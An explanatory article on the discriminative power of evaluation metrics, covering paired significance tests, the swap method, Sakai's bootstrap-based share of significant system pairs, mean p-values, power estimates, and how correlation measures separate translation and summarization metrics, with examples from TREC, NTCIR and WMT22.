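# Discriminative power of evaluation metrics: separating systems statistically, and how correlation measures differ in separating metrics

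## Systems, scores and significance tests

The discriminative power of an evaluation measure is how readily it separates the things it compares by more than chance. The term comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) defines it as the proportion of system pairs whose difference in effectiveness is statistically significant. Researchers in machine translation and summarization have since also used it to judge the measures they use to rate evaluation metrics. In both uses, a *system* is whatever is being evaluated, such as a search engine, a translation model or a summarizer. An *input* is one test item that every system receives, such as a topic or query in search, a segment in translation or a document in summarization. A *metric* is an automatic procedure that scores a system's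 output on an input.

*A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Smucker, Allan and Carterette, 2007) compares two search engines that research groups entered in TREC 3, the third Text Retrieval Conference, where every group runs its engine on the same documents and the same 50 topics. Human assessors supply relevance judgments, the labels saying which documents answer a topic. The engines are scored by average precision, which is computed for each topic by going down the engine's ranked list, noting at each relevant document what share of the list so far is relevant, and averaging those shares over all the relevant documents known for the topic, with a zero for each one the engine missed. Over the 50 topics, system A averaged 0.258 and system B 0.206. The gap of 0.052 is a quarter of B's score, but whoever adopts A will use it on other topics and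 has to decide whether the gap would hold on a new set of them.

### The score table and paired differences

With *N* systems and *M* inputs, one metric fills a table of *N* × *M* scores, and a system's overall score is usually the mean of its row. *N* tends to be small, from a handful to a few dozen, while *M* runs from tens to thousands. SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings that Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, use among others, has 16 systems and 100 inputs. For a comparison of two systems only two rows matter, and a third row that one gets by subtraction:

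| | Input 1 | Input 2 | … | Input *M* | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $x_{A1}$ | $x_{A2}$ | … | $x_{AM}$ | $\bar{x}_A$ |
| System B | $x_{B1}$ | $x_{B2}$ | … | $x_{BM}$ | $\bar{x}_B$ |
| Difference | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | … | $D_M$ | $\bar{D}$ |

Each $D_j$ is A's score minus B's on the same input. On one TREC topic, A scored 0.499 and B scored 0.577, so $D_j$ was −0.078. A scored higher on only 29 of the 50 topics, so its higher mean comes in large part from the size of its wins. A different sample of topics could easily include fewer large wins.

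Working with the differences rather than the two separate means removes a large source of noise, because some topics are harder than others for every engine. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the comparison with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence that the second student is better.

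The algebra is short. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives the variance of the mean difference when both systems answer the same inputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B}{M}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two systems' scores, and *r* is the correlation between those scores across inputs. If the systems answer separate sets of inputs, the last term drops out. The correlation is positive whenever the two systems broadly agree on which inputs are hard, so pairing nearly always helps. When both systems' scores have the same variance, the share of variance that pairing removes equals the correlation between them: a correlation of 0.5 cuts it in half. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula takes 1/6 to 1/12.)

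The benefit of pairing varies a good deal in practice. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) estimated how much the variance increases without pairing in human ratings of translations. The average increase ranged from 16% to 181% across six datasets. Because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, an increase of 181% means that an unpaired comparison needs almost three times as many rated segments to reach the same precision.

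Pairing cancels only the difficulty that the systems share. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and this noise stays in *D* unless the experimenter averages over repeated answers. Wang calculates both effects for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with a model that solves about half of them. To reach the usual standard of significance, two models must differ by 11 percentage points without pairing and by 8 with it. Pairing and averaging together reduce the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

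### Null hypothesis, p-value and the two kinds of error

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which assumes that there is no real difference. For the two search engines, the null hypothesis is that A and B are equally good and the gap of 0.052 is luck. Smucker and colleagues tested this with a permutation test. If the two engines were identical, it would be arbitrary which of a topic's two scores was labeled A and which B. So they swapped the labels at random, topic by topic, and computed the gap again. In 1,380 of 100,000 such relabelings, the gap reached 0.052 in one direction or the other.

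The resulting fraction, 0.0138, is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis holds. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which would depend on how plausible a real difference was before the experiment. The experimenter rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a threshold called the significance level, by convention usually 0.05. At that level, A is significantly better than B. The threshold is arbitrary, and Smucker and colleagues remark that there is little difference between a p-value of 0.049 and one of 0.051. Discriminative power in its simplest form counts the system pairs with p-values below the threshold, so it is partly arbitrary too.

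A Type I error is a significant test result when systems A and B are equally good, and a Type II error is a non-significant result when A is better. Power is the probability that the test detects a true difference of a given size, which equals one minus the Type II error rate for differences of that size.

Nobody knows the true difference between two real search engines, so nobody can count how often a significance test is wrong about them. In *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) used simulation instead. They fitted statistical models to the scores of TREC systems, set the true means themselves, and generated scores for any number of new topics. With equal true means, 50 topics and a significance level of 0.05, the common t-test gave false positives in 5% of cases, matching the significance level. When the true gap in average precision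 was 0.01, only 9.47% of comparisons were significant, so an experimenter with 50 topics would miss an improvement of that size about nine times in ten.

Power depends on the size of the true difference, how much the per-input differences scatter, and the number of inputs. The t-test result that Smucker and colleagues report for the TREC pair implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.15 among the 50 differences, nearly three times their mean. Dividing by the square root of 50 gives a standard error of about 0.02 for the mean. The observed gap of 0.052 is about two and a half standard errors from zero, so the test detects it. A true gap of 0.01 would be half a standard error and would usually go undetected. Four times as many topics would halve the standard error, and so would a metric whose differences scatter half as much around the same mean. The choice of metric affects discriminative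 power through this scatter, relative to the size of the gap.

Sample size alone can drastically change how often a test detects a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a population in which 65% of people prefer system B. A sample of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will show one only about 30% of the time.

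Researchers disagree about how far a significant result generalises beyond the inputs tested. Miller treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and Urbano and colleagues also want to draw conclusions about unseen topics. Smucker and colleagues object that TREC topics are not a random sample, because organisers select them by hand, partly for the number of relevant documents they expect to find. On this view, the permutation test supports the conclusion that arbitrary system labels do not explain the difference in scores on the 50 topics. Extending that conclusion to other topics requires a separate argument about how the collection was built.

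That objection has merit, but it limits how widely a conclusion applies more than it undermines significance testing itself. An experimenter who cannot rule out luck on the tested topics cannot support a claim about other topics. An easier problem to solve arises when inputs come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Because these inputs are not independent, a standard error that ignores the grouping can be far too small. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated without accounting for grouping.

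### Comparing systems and comparing metrics

Changing the metric changes the two engines' scores, the values of *D* and the p-value, even when the topics and relevance judgments stay the same. One can therefore compare metrics by testing every pair of systems in a large set and counting how many pairs each metric separates. Webber and colleagues did this with 129 sets of results from TREC 8, which make 8,256 pairs. Precision at ten, the share of relevant documents among the first ten, separated 64.5% of the pairs. nDCG, which here credits relevant documents down to rank 1,000 and gives more credit to the higher ranks, separated 71.8%, or about 600 more pairs. A more discriminative metric is useful because it yields significant results with fewer topics, which saves assessors' time.

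The same comparison arises with AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. The usual metric is success rate, which gives an agent 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, found that about 75% of comparisons on single tasks were ties under this metric. In a tie, *D* is zero and the input does not help separate the two agents. Diaz's alternative compares how soon each agent reaches each stage of partial progress, which reduces ties to about 35%. After a correction for the large number of tests, success rate separated 58.5% of model pairs with statistical significance, and the alternative separated 78.4%.

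The measures discussed so far separate systems, but similar measures can separate metrics. Dozens of metrics exist for translation and summarization, and someone has to decide which to trust. The usual method is meta-evaluation, in which people score the same outputs to produce a second *N* × *M* table, and a metric is considered good to the extent that its table agrees with the human one. The number that expresses this agreement is called a *meta-metric*. It is usually a correlation measure, which combines a correlation coefficient with a rule for grouping the scores before the coefficient is computed.

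Chance affects comparisons between metrics just as it affects comparisons between search engines. If two hypothetical metrics correlate with human scores at 0.62 and 0.58, another set of inputs might reverse their order. The null hypothesis is now that the two metrics agree equally well with human scores, and the p-value is calculated for the difference between their correlations. Gao, Hu and colleagues borrowed the term "discriminative power" from search evaluation and applied it to how well correlation measures separate metrics, using a set of 32 metrics.

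The choice of meta-metric can matter more than the choice of metric did at TREC. Gao, Sicilia and Shi compared 31 metrics, which form 465 pairs, for English–German translation at WMT22, the 2022 round of an annual translation competition. For each metric, they averaged the scores of each of 14 translation systems and correlated these averages with the human ones. With Kendall's tau, a coefficient that uses only the order of the systems, 196 pairs of metrics (42%) differed significantly. With Pearson's r, which also uses the distances between scores, 355 pairs (76%) differed significantly on the same data.

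| What one compares | What one compares it with | Data | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search systems | Precision at ten | TREC 8, 129 systems | 64.5% |
| Search systems | nDCG to rank 1,000 | TREC 8, 129 systems | 71.8% |
| Translation metrics | Kendall's tau with human scores | WMT22 English–German, 31 metrics | 42% |
| Translation metrics | Pearson's r with human scores | WMT22 English–German, 31 metrics | 76% |

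The percentages for systems cannot be compared with those for metrics, because both depend on how different the compared items are to begin with. Within one dataset, the percentages show which measure yields more statistically significant differences.

Significance tests do not show whether a metric measures what it should. Diaz separates sensitivity from validity for this reason, and writes of sensitivity that "we are only interested in detecting a difference, not detecting an accurate difference". Sakai, who introduced discriminative power to search evaluation in 2006, concedes in *A Closer Look at Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Quantification* (2021) that a highly discriminative measure is not necessarily correct, but adds that without some discrimination an experiment permits no conclusion. Webber and colleagues give the example of a metric that ranks systems by name. If it gives each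 system a fixed score based on its place in the alphabet, the score difference *D* between any two systems is the same on every topic. The scatter is then zero, and every pair of systems differs significantly, whatever documents the engines return.

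## Ways to score how well a metric separates systems

Researchers first scored how well search metrics separate systems by counting how often two systems changed places when the queries changed, without a significance test. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, compared nine retrieval methods over 21 sets of queries. For each pair of methods, they took the more frequent winner to be the better one and counted every win by the other as an error. If method A wins on 18 query sets and B on 3, the pair has an error rate of 3 in 21. They counted two scores within a preset margin of each other as a tie.

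Common metrics differed considerably in their error rates. On average, precision at 30 had about twice the error rate of average precision. For precision at ten, Buckley and Voorhees advised experimenters to use many more than 50 queries or require a very large difference before concluding that one system is better.

Voorhees and Buckley (2002) introduced the version now known as the swap method in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*. The method splits the topics into two halves, computes the mean difference between two systems in each half, and records a swap if the sign changes. Repeating this over many splits and many pairs of systems gives the probability that a difference of a given size will reverse on another topic set of the same size. These probabilities were higher than Voorhees and Buckley had expected.

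Splitting a collection of 50 topics yields two sets of only 25, so Voorhees and Buckley measured swap rates up to 25 topics and extrapolated from there. Estimates for larger sets depend heavily on that extrapolation, because the swap rate can change substantially between 25 and 50 topics. For example, Smucker and colleagues compared two TREC 3 engines whose per-topic differences have a mean of 0.052 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. If 0.052 is the true gap, then under a normal approximation the engines would change places about 8% of the time between two separate sets of 25 topics, and about 1.4% of the time between two separate sets of 50.

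Letting the two sets overlap avoids the limit on their size. In an addendum to a paper on topic sampling, Sakai describes drawing each set independently from the full collection, with or without replacement. However, sets that share topics will agree more often than sets with no topics in common.

### The share of significant pairs

Sakai's 2006 method applies a significance test to the full topic set instead of splitting it. In *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, Sakai describes scoring *N* systems with a metric, computing a p-value for each of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and reporting the share of pairs with a p-value below a chosen significance level α. To compare metrics, one repeats this for each metric with the same systems, topics and α. Holding α fixed is meant to keep the risk of a Type I error the same for every metric, so that a higher share reflects more sensitivity and not a laxer standard.

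The original test was a paired bootstrap. It subtracts the mean of the per-topic differences $D_1, \dots, D_M$ from each difference, which keeps their scatter but makes their mean zero, as the null hypothesis requires. It then draws a sample of *M* values from this set with replacement, typically 1,000 times, and divides each sample's mean by its standard error. The p-value is the proportion of samples in which this ratio is at least as far from zero as in the real data. Any other paired test can replace the bootstrap, and Webber and colleagues used a t-test. Testing thousands of pairs one at a time lets false positives accumulate, which is why Sakai calls a joint test of all pairs "more appropriate" in *BOOTS*, the page for a toolkit that runs these bootstrap tests.

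The share of system pairs that a metric separates depends on the chosen significance level α, so Sakai also plots the p-values themselves. Each metric gets one curve, which shows the p-values of all system pairs sorted from largest to smallest. The number of pairs before the curve drops below α, such as 0.05 or 0.01, is the number that the metric fails to separate at that level. A curve closer to the origin means higher discriminative power. If two curves cross, which metric is better depends on α.

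The same tests yield an estimate of how large a gap in mean score must be to reach significance with a given number of topics. For average precision on one collection of 50 Chinese topics, the estimate was 0.09 at the 0.05 level. This is a rough guide for a whole set of systems, not a cutoff for each pair, because significance in a pairwise test also depends on how much that pair's score differences vary across topics. The TREC 3 engines, for example, differed significantly with a gap of only 0.052, also over 50 topics. The joint test, the randomised Tukey HSD, does have a single cutoff. It compares every gap with the same chance distribution, the distance between the best and worst system means after random shuffling, so significance depends only on the size of the gap. Sakai can therefore use the smallest significant gap as the estimate.

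### What Sakai found on NTCIR data

Sakai (2007), in *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests*, compared seven metrics on four data sets from the cross-language track of NTCIR, a Japanese series of evaluations similar to TREC. Some of the metrics used graded relevance, which gives a highly relevant document more credit than a partially relevant one, and some used a geometric mean over topics instead of the ordinary mean. The results broadly agreed with those of the swap method. According to Webber and colleagues' summary of the 2006 study, Q-measure, average precision and nDCG were the most discriminative metrics and precision at 1,000 was the least.

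The last of these is odd because precision at 1,000 had one of the lowest reversal rates in the study by Buckley and Voorhees. Ties may partly explain this. If most systems score nearly the same under a metric, few pairs differ by more than the tie margin, so there are few reversals to count, and there may also be few significant differences. The two studies used different data, so the comparison is imperfect, but a low reversal rate does not guarantee high discriminative power.

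Q-measure is Sakai's own metric, a graded version of average precision. Where average precision uses the precision at each relevant document's rank *r*, Q-measure uses a blended ratio:

$$BR(r) = \frac{C(r) + \beta\, cg(r)}{r + \beta\, cg^{*}(r)}$$

Here *C*(*r*) is the number of relevant documents down to rank *r*, and *cg*(*r*) is the sum of their gain values, for example 3 for highly relevant, 2 for relevant and 1 for partially relevant. The starred term is the same sum for an ideal ranking. When β is zero, Q-measure equals average precision. A larger β reduces the penalty for ranking relevant documents low.

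A companion study, Sakai's *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2007), used the NTCIR-5 collections, with 50 Chinese and 47 Japanese topics. It included only the best run (one system's set of results) from each of 15 teams, because two runs from one team can be almost identical. The table shows how many of the 105 pairs of runs differed significantly, with gain values of 3, 2 and 1.

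| Metric | Chinese, 0.05 | Chinese, 0.01 | Japanese, 0.05 | Japanese, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-measure (β = 1) | 79 | 68 | 77 | 57 |
| Generalised average precision | 80 | 64 | 73 | 61 |
| Average precision | 77 | 64 | 74 | 58 |
| nDCG (logarithm base 2) | 74 | 59 | 68 | 61 |
| nDCG (logarithm base 100) | 71 | 49 | 65 | 53 |

On the Japanese data, the ranking of the metrics depends on the significance level. Q-measure separates nine more pairs than nDCG with base 2 at the 0.05 level and four fewer at the 0.01 level. Apart from nDCG with base 100, which does badly nearly everywhere, the metrics usually differ by no more than ten pairs. The pairs are also not independent, because each run appears in 14 of them. This evidence is enough to reject nDCG with base 100, but not to rank Q-measure confidently above average precision.

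The estimated score gaps also cannot show which metric separates systems better. On the Chinese data at the 0.05 level, Q-measure required a gap of 0.10 and average precision required 0.09, yet Q-measure separated more pairs of systems. The two metrics spread systems over different ranges, so the same gap does not represent the same improvement in both.

The share of system pairs that a metric separates significantly also depends heavily on which systems are included. Webber and colleagues kept every run submitted to TREC, including weak and possibly defective ones, while some researchers discard the worst quarter. Almost every strong system significantly beats almost every very weak one under any metric, so keeping the weak runs raises all the percentages and shrinks the differences between metrics. A small difference in discriminative power across all runs can therefore reflect a large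 one among the systems worth comparing.

### Mean p-values and estimates of power

Counting pairs below a threshold discards most of the information in the p-values, since a pair at 0.051 counts the same as a pair at 0.9. Valcarce and colleagues (2020), who study recommender systems, proposed averaging the p-values over all pairs instead. A lower mean indicates a more discriminative metric. The mean equals the area under Sakai's sorted curve divided by the number of pairs, and it needs no significance level. Researchers have since applied it to correlation measures.

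Averaging p-values has its own weakness, because the pairs of systems that no metric could separate dominate the mean. When two systems are truly equal, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. If a fifth of the pairs are truly equal, they alone add about 0.1 to the mean, however well the metric separates the rest. One of those pairs could get a p-value of 0.3 or 0.8 by chance, and that difference changes the mean far more than a drop from 0.04 to 0.001 in a pair that really differs.

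Suppose metrics A and B score the same 100 pairs of systems. Under A, 80 pairs have a p-value of 0.001 and 20 have a p-value of 0.5. Under B, all 100 pairs have a p-value of 0.10. The mean p-value is 0.1008 for A and 0.10 for B, so B is slightly better by this score. At the 0.05 level, however, A separates 80 pairs and B separates none.

Sakai's count is not clearly better than the mean here, because which metric it favours can depend on the number of inputs. If the experimenter doubled the inputs and the average gaps and scatter stayed the same, metric B's p-values would fall to about 0.02 and it would separate all 100 pairs. The p-values for metric A's 20 weak pairs would fall only to about 0.34, so A would still separate 80.

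| Score | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Significant pairs at 0.05 | 80 | 0 |
| Mean p-value | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| Significant pairs with twice the inputs | 80 | 100 |
| Inputs for 80% power on the median pair, relative to now | 0.7 times | 2.9 times |

The last row shows a third kind of score, the number of inputs a metric needs before a test will reliably detect the differences between systems. The calculation treats the observed gaps as the true ones and uses a normal approximation. A does much better on this score, since with A the typical pair of systems would need fewer inputs than the experiment already has.

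*Rank-Deviation Quality* (Zhou, Moschitti and Class, 2026) uses this power-based approach on 5,000 searches for places such as restaurants and hotels. It compares 12 ranking systems, built by combining four models with three sets of input features, which gives 66 pairs. On all 5,000 queries, 46 of the 66 pairs differed significantly under all 13 metric settings. With so many queries, it is hard to tell which metric is more sensitive by counting significant pairs, because most pairs are significant under all of them.

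So they measured how many queries each metric needs to separate the systems. For values of *n* from 25 to 2,000, they drew 300 random subsets of *n* queries, ran a permutation test on every pair of systems in every subset, and took the share of subsets with a significant result as the power for that pair. They summarized the results with the median power over the 66 pairs at 100 queries, and the median over pairs of the smallest *n* at which power reaches 80%. A pair that never reaches 80% counts as needing infinitely many queries, which would make a mean infinite but not necessarily the median.

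| Metric, reading the first five results | Median power at 100 queries | Median queries for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-Deviation Quality, strict setting | 0.353 | 350 |
| Rank-biased precision, persistence 0.9 | 0.287 | 450 |
| nDCG, graded by inverse rank | 0.233 | 625 |
| nDCG, binary | 0.230 | 475 |
| Average precision | 0.177 | 1,000 |
| Rank-biased precision, persistence 0.5 | 0.165 | 750 |

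Rank-Deviation Quality, which the paper introduces, scores a result list by how far each returned item is from its position in a reference ranking. Rank-biased precision assumes that a reader continues from each result to the next with a fixed probability, called the persistence, and weights each position by the probability that the reader reaches it.

The two columns give slightly different orders. Average precision has more power at 100 queries than rank-biased precision with persistence 0.5 but needs more queries to reach 80%. This difference means little, because the simulation error in each power estimate is as large as 0.029, and the larger numbers in the second column are coarse: above 500 queries, Zhou and colleagues tried only 750, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000. The gap between 350 queries and 1,000 is too large to dismiss in this way, and it matters to anyone paying for reference rankings.

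The median also hides how much power varies between pairs. At the 10th percentile of pairs, power at 100 queries lay between 0.043 and 0.067 for every metric setting. A test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result about that often when there is no difference, so with 100 queries no metric separated the hardest pairs much better than chance. At the 90th percentile, power exceeded 0.6 for most settings.

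The new metric's lead warrants caution. The metric has two adjustable parameters, and its median power ranged from 0.230 to 0.353 over 25 combinations of them, so the strict setting in the table is the best of the 25. Sixteen of the combinations beat rank-biased precision with persistence 0.9. The scoring method also carries over to other data more easily than the ranking of the metrics does. On the public TREC Deep Learning queries, nDCG had a median power of 0.437 at 100 queries, compared with 0.367 for the simplest version of Rank-Deviation Quality, though this test included only four systems (six pairs).

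### A score without a significance test

Researchers who evaluate language models use similar vocabulary for something rather different. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose a Discriminability Score for benchmarks, fixed sets of questions on which models compete. The metric stays much the same, usually the share of questions answered correctly, and the set of inputs is what changes. For a benchmark on which the models' scores have mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation σ,

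$$DS = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{s}} \sqrt{\text{share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than } 0.02}$$

They describe the score as based partly on "the statistical significance of pairwise differences", but its formula contains no significance test. It uses only each model's overall score, not the number of questions or the scatter of the per-question differences.

In their results for 11 models on 15 benchmarks, AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, has one of the highest scores, 0.74, and anything above 0.4 counts as good. The competition has only 30 problems, so any two models that differ by even one problem are at least 3.3 percentage points apart, which exceeds the 0.02 gap. But a model that solves 30% of such problems has a standard error of about 8 points. Using fewer questions would, if anything, raise the score, because chance would spread the models further apart, while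 a significance test would separate fewer of them.

A second difficulty is that dividing by the mean lowers the scores of easier tests. On ARC, a science test, the models' scores run from 56% to 95%, and on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 11% to 32%. ARC's range is nearly twice as wide, yet its Discriminability Score is 0.11 and IFBench's is 0.31, largely because ARC's mean is higher. Counting wrong answers instead of right ones would change the Discriminability Scores but leave every p-value the same.

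As Sakai points out, a statistically significant difference can be too small for a user to notice, and with thousands of inputs this happens often. A fixed margin of 0.02 addresses this problem, but it is a judgement about which differences matter and cannot replace a calculation of what chance would produce. Counting only the pairs that differ significantly and by at least 0.02 would account for both chance and the size of the difference.

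### Why some metrics separate more systems

On the same inputs, one metric separates two systems better than another only if it makes their mean difference larger relative to the scatter. The depth to which a metric is computed has the largest known effect on this ratio. Across five TREC collections, Webber and colleagues found that nDCG to rank 1,000 separated 70% of system pairs on average and average precision to the same depth 68%, compared with 59% for precision at ten. nDCG led on three collections and average precision on two. To explain nDCG's advantage over shallower metrics, they varied depth and metric separately on the TREC 8 runs. With assessors' judgments to depth 100 and every metric computed to that depth, the best variant of average precision separated 71.6% of pairs and recall, the weakest metric, 67.6%, a difference of 4 points. Depth mattered more than the choice of metric,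 since cutting it to ten lowered the figure for that variant by 5.6 points and for recall by 7.3.

Which system pairs come out significant also matters. Webber and colleagues ranked the pairs by p-value under each metric and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders. The ranking under nDCG to depth 10 had a tau of 0.96 with the ranking under rank-biased precision to depth 10, but only 0.76 with the ranking under nDCG to depth 100. Changing the depth of nDCG therefore altered the ranking more than switching to rank-biased precision at the same depth.

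A plausible reason is that a deeper metric averages over more documents within each topic, so a single lucky hit counts for less and the differences between systems vary less from topic to topic. One relevant document more or less changes precision at ten by 0.1. The effect appears even within the top five results. When Zhou and colleagues raised the persistence of rank-biased precision from 0.5 to 0.9, its median power rose from 0.165 to 0.287. The higher persistence raises the weight of the fifth position from a sixteenth of the first position's weight to about two thirds of it.

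Evaluating more of each ranking does not help separate systems if the metric ignores the order of the documents it covers. The version of nDCG in Sakai's NTCIR experiments applies no discount until the rank exceeds the base of its logarithm, so with a base of 100 a relevant document contributes the same at rank 1 as at rank 100. A system that moves relevant documents from the bottom of the first hundred to the top gets the same score, and the mean difference between systems shrinks. On the Chinese data, with gain values of 10, 5 and 1 and a significance level of 0.01, Sakai found that a base of 5 separated 64% of system pairs and a base of 100 separated 45%.

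The evaluation depth can also exceed what the assessors have judged. TREC assessors judge only a pool of the top documents from contributing systems, and documents outside it count as irrelevant. Precision and rank-biased precision lost discriminative power when Webber and colleagues computed them at depths far beyond the pool. nDCG and their variant of average precision kept gaining discriminative power or levelled off up to rank 1,000, even when the pool held only the top five documents from each contributing system.

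Graded relevance judgments do not reliably make a metric better at separating systems, even though they can distinguish two systems that return equally many relevant documents of different quality. In Sakai's experiments, graded generalised average precision did not consistently beat binary average precision. Q-measure with β = 1 beat binary average precision under all four combinations of gain values and significance level on the Chinese data, but not on the Japanese data. Zhou and colleagues converted their reference rankings into grades for nDCG in two ways, and neither clearly improved on binary nDCG. Finer grades widen the gap between two systems on some inputs, but they can increase the scatter just as much.

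Scaling within each topic also affects the scatter. Standard average precision divides by the number of known relevant documents, even when that number exceeds the number of results scored. In TREC 8, 20 of the 50 topics had more than 100 relevant documents. If only the top 100 results are scored, no system can score 1 on those topics, which shrinks the differences between systems there but not on other topics. This unevenness raises the scatter relative to the mean. Webber and colleagues found that judging fewer documents increased discriminative power under this scaling, because a smaller pool lowers the number of known relevant documents and so reduces the shrinkage. They recommend dividing by the smaller of the scoring depth and the number of relevant documents.

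## How the choice of significance test changes the result

Discriminative power depends on the significance test as well as on the metric. Smucker and colleagues applied five tests to the same 50 score differences between two TREC 3 engines and got p-values from 0.0107 to 0.3222. Three of the five tests separate the engines at the 0.05 level.

| Test | What it computes from the differences *D* | Null hypothesis | p-value |
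|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap (shift method) | Mean, compared with the means of resampled differences | Both systems' scores are random samples from one distribution | 0.0107 |
| Permutation | Mean, compared with the means after random sign flips | The systems are identical and their labels arbitrary | 0.0138 |
| Paired t-test | Mean divided by its standard error | Both systems' scores are random samples from one normal distribution | 0.0153 |
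| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Sum of the ranks of the positive differences | Both systems have the same distribution of scores | 0.0560 |
| Sign | Number of positive differences | Both systems have the same distribution of scores | 0.3222 |

### What each test computes

The t-test divides the mean difference over *M* inputs by an estimate of its standard error, where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences:

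$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D / \sqrt{M}}$$

The p-value comes from the t-distribution with *M* − 1 degrees of freedom, which is slightly wider than the normal distribution because $s_D$ is an estimate. The textbook derivation assumes that the differences are normally distributed. In practice only their mean has to be close to normal, and by the central limit theorem it becomes so as *M* grows, for almost any distribution of *D*. The hypothesis of interest is then that the true mean difference is zero.

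Suppose two systems differ by −0.4, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 on four topics. The mean difference is 0.175, with a standard error of 0.27, so *t* is 0.66 and the p-value is about 0.56.

The Wilcoxon test replaces the differences with ranks. It sorts them by absolute size, gives tied values their average rank, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones:

$$W^{+} = \sum_{j:\,D_j > 0} R_j$$

In the example the ranks are 2.5, 1, 2.5 and 4, so $W^{+}$ is 2.5 + 4 = 6.5. If each sign were a coin toss, the expected sum would be 5, half the total of all the ranks. Of the 16 possible sign patterns, 12 give a sum at least 1.5 away from 5, so the p-value is 0.75. Changing the largest difference from 0.8 to 0.5 would lower the mean to 0.1 but leave $W^{+}$ at 6.5. Treating the signs as coin tosses also requires *D* to be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, so that a difference of 0.3 is as likely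 in A's favour as in B's.

The sign test ignores the size of the differences between systems. It counts the topics on which A wins, leaving out ties, and compares the count with a binomial distribution. For the TREC pair, A has 29 wins in 50, which could easily occur by chance. The result also depends on what counts as a tie. When Smucker and colleagues treated differences up to 0.01 as ties, the p-value was 0.3604. It fell to 0.0987 when they raised the limit to 0.05.

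In the permutation test, swapping the two systems' labels on a topic flips the sign of their score difference. The Wilcoxon and sign tests use the same random flips but replace the mean with another statistic. Wilcoxon proposed ranks in 1945 to make the calculation quick by hand, a reason that no longer applies. Someone who reports a difference in means but tests ranks has not tested the quantity they reported. Permutation and bootstrap tests can be used with any statistic, including a correlation coefficient, while the t-test applies only to means.

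The shift version of the bootstrap resamples the differences as Sakai's version does, but it shifts the plain means to centre on zero and compares them with the observed mean. In simulations by Urbano and colleagues with 50 topics, its false positive rate was 5.9% at the 0.05 level and 1.4% at the 0.01 level. Sakai's version divides each mean by its standard error, which should remove most of the bias because it allows for uncertainty about the scatter, as the t-test does. These error rates are therefore not direct evidence against Sakai's early results.

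Permutation and bootstrap p-values also have simulation error. Smucker and colleagues estimated that with 100,000 relabelings, a p-value of 0.05 has an error of about 0.001. By the same formula, 1,000 relabelings would give an error of about 0.01, enough to move borderline pairs of systems across the significance threshold.

The five p-values for the TREC 3 engines are typical. Smucker and colleagues ran the tests on 18,820 pairs of runs from five TREC rounds and set aside the pairs that were overwhelmingly significant under every test. On the remaining 11,986 pairs, the p-values from the t-test, the bootstrap and the permutation test typically differed from one another by about 0.01. The Wilcoxon p-values differed from those of these three tests by about 0.15, and the sign test p-values by about 0.26. Larger gaps among the three were rare, but for two pairs the permutation test gave about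 0.07 while the t-test gave 0.17 and 0.22.

### The dispute over the Wilcoxon test

Smucker and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using the Wilcoxon and sign tests. Parapar, Losada and colleagues objected in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2020) that this conclusion treats the permutation test's results as the truth. The permutation test also makes errors, so when another test gives a different result, that result may be correct.

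Like Urbano and colleagues, Parapar and colleagues used simulation, with models of 268 TREC runs. For each run and query, they fitted one distribution to the retrieval scores of relevant documents and another to the scores of the rest. They drew two ranked lists from the same model to get a pair with no true difference. To create a true difference, they raised the average score of the relevant documents in one model by up to 30%. The Wilcoxon and permutation tests had Type I error rates near 5%, and the other three tests had lower rates. The sign and Wilcoxon tests had the most power and the bootstrap the least.

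Urbano and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from Parapar and colleagues. Their simulation generated new topics for a pair of engines, while Parapar and colleagues generated new rankings for the same topics. The Wilcoxon and sign tests exceeded the 5% error rate, and the excess grew with the number of topics. The sign test had the least power and the bootstrap nearly always had the most. Wilcoxon was slightly more powerful than the t-test for average precision but less so for nDCG over the first 20 results. Urbano and colleagues recommended the t-test for means and the permutation test for other statistics, because both tests kept to the 5% error rate and lost little power.

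Part of the disagreement about power probably comes from how each group simulated an improvement. Parapar and colleagues improved the model for every query by the same percentage. Some queries still got worse by chance, but a change that helps a little on almost every query suits a test that counts or ranks wins. Many real changes to a search engine help a lot on some topics and hurt on others.

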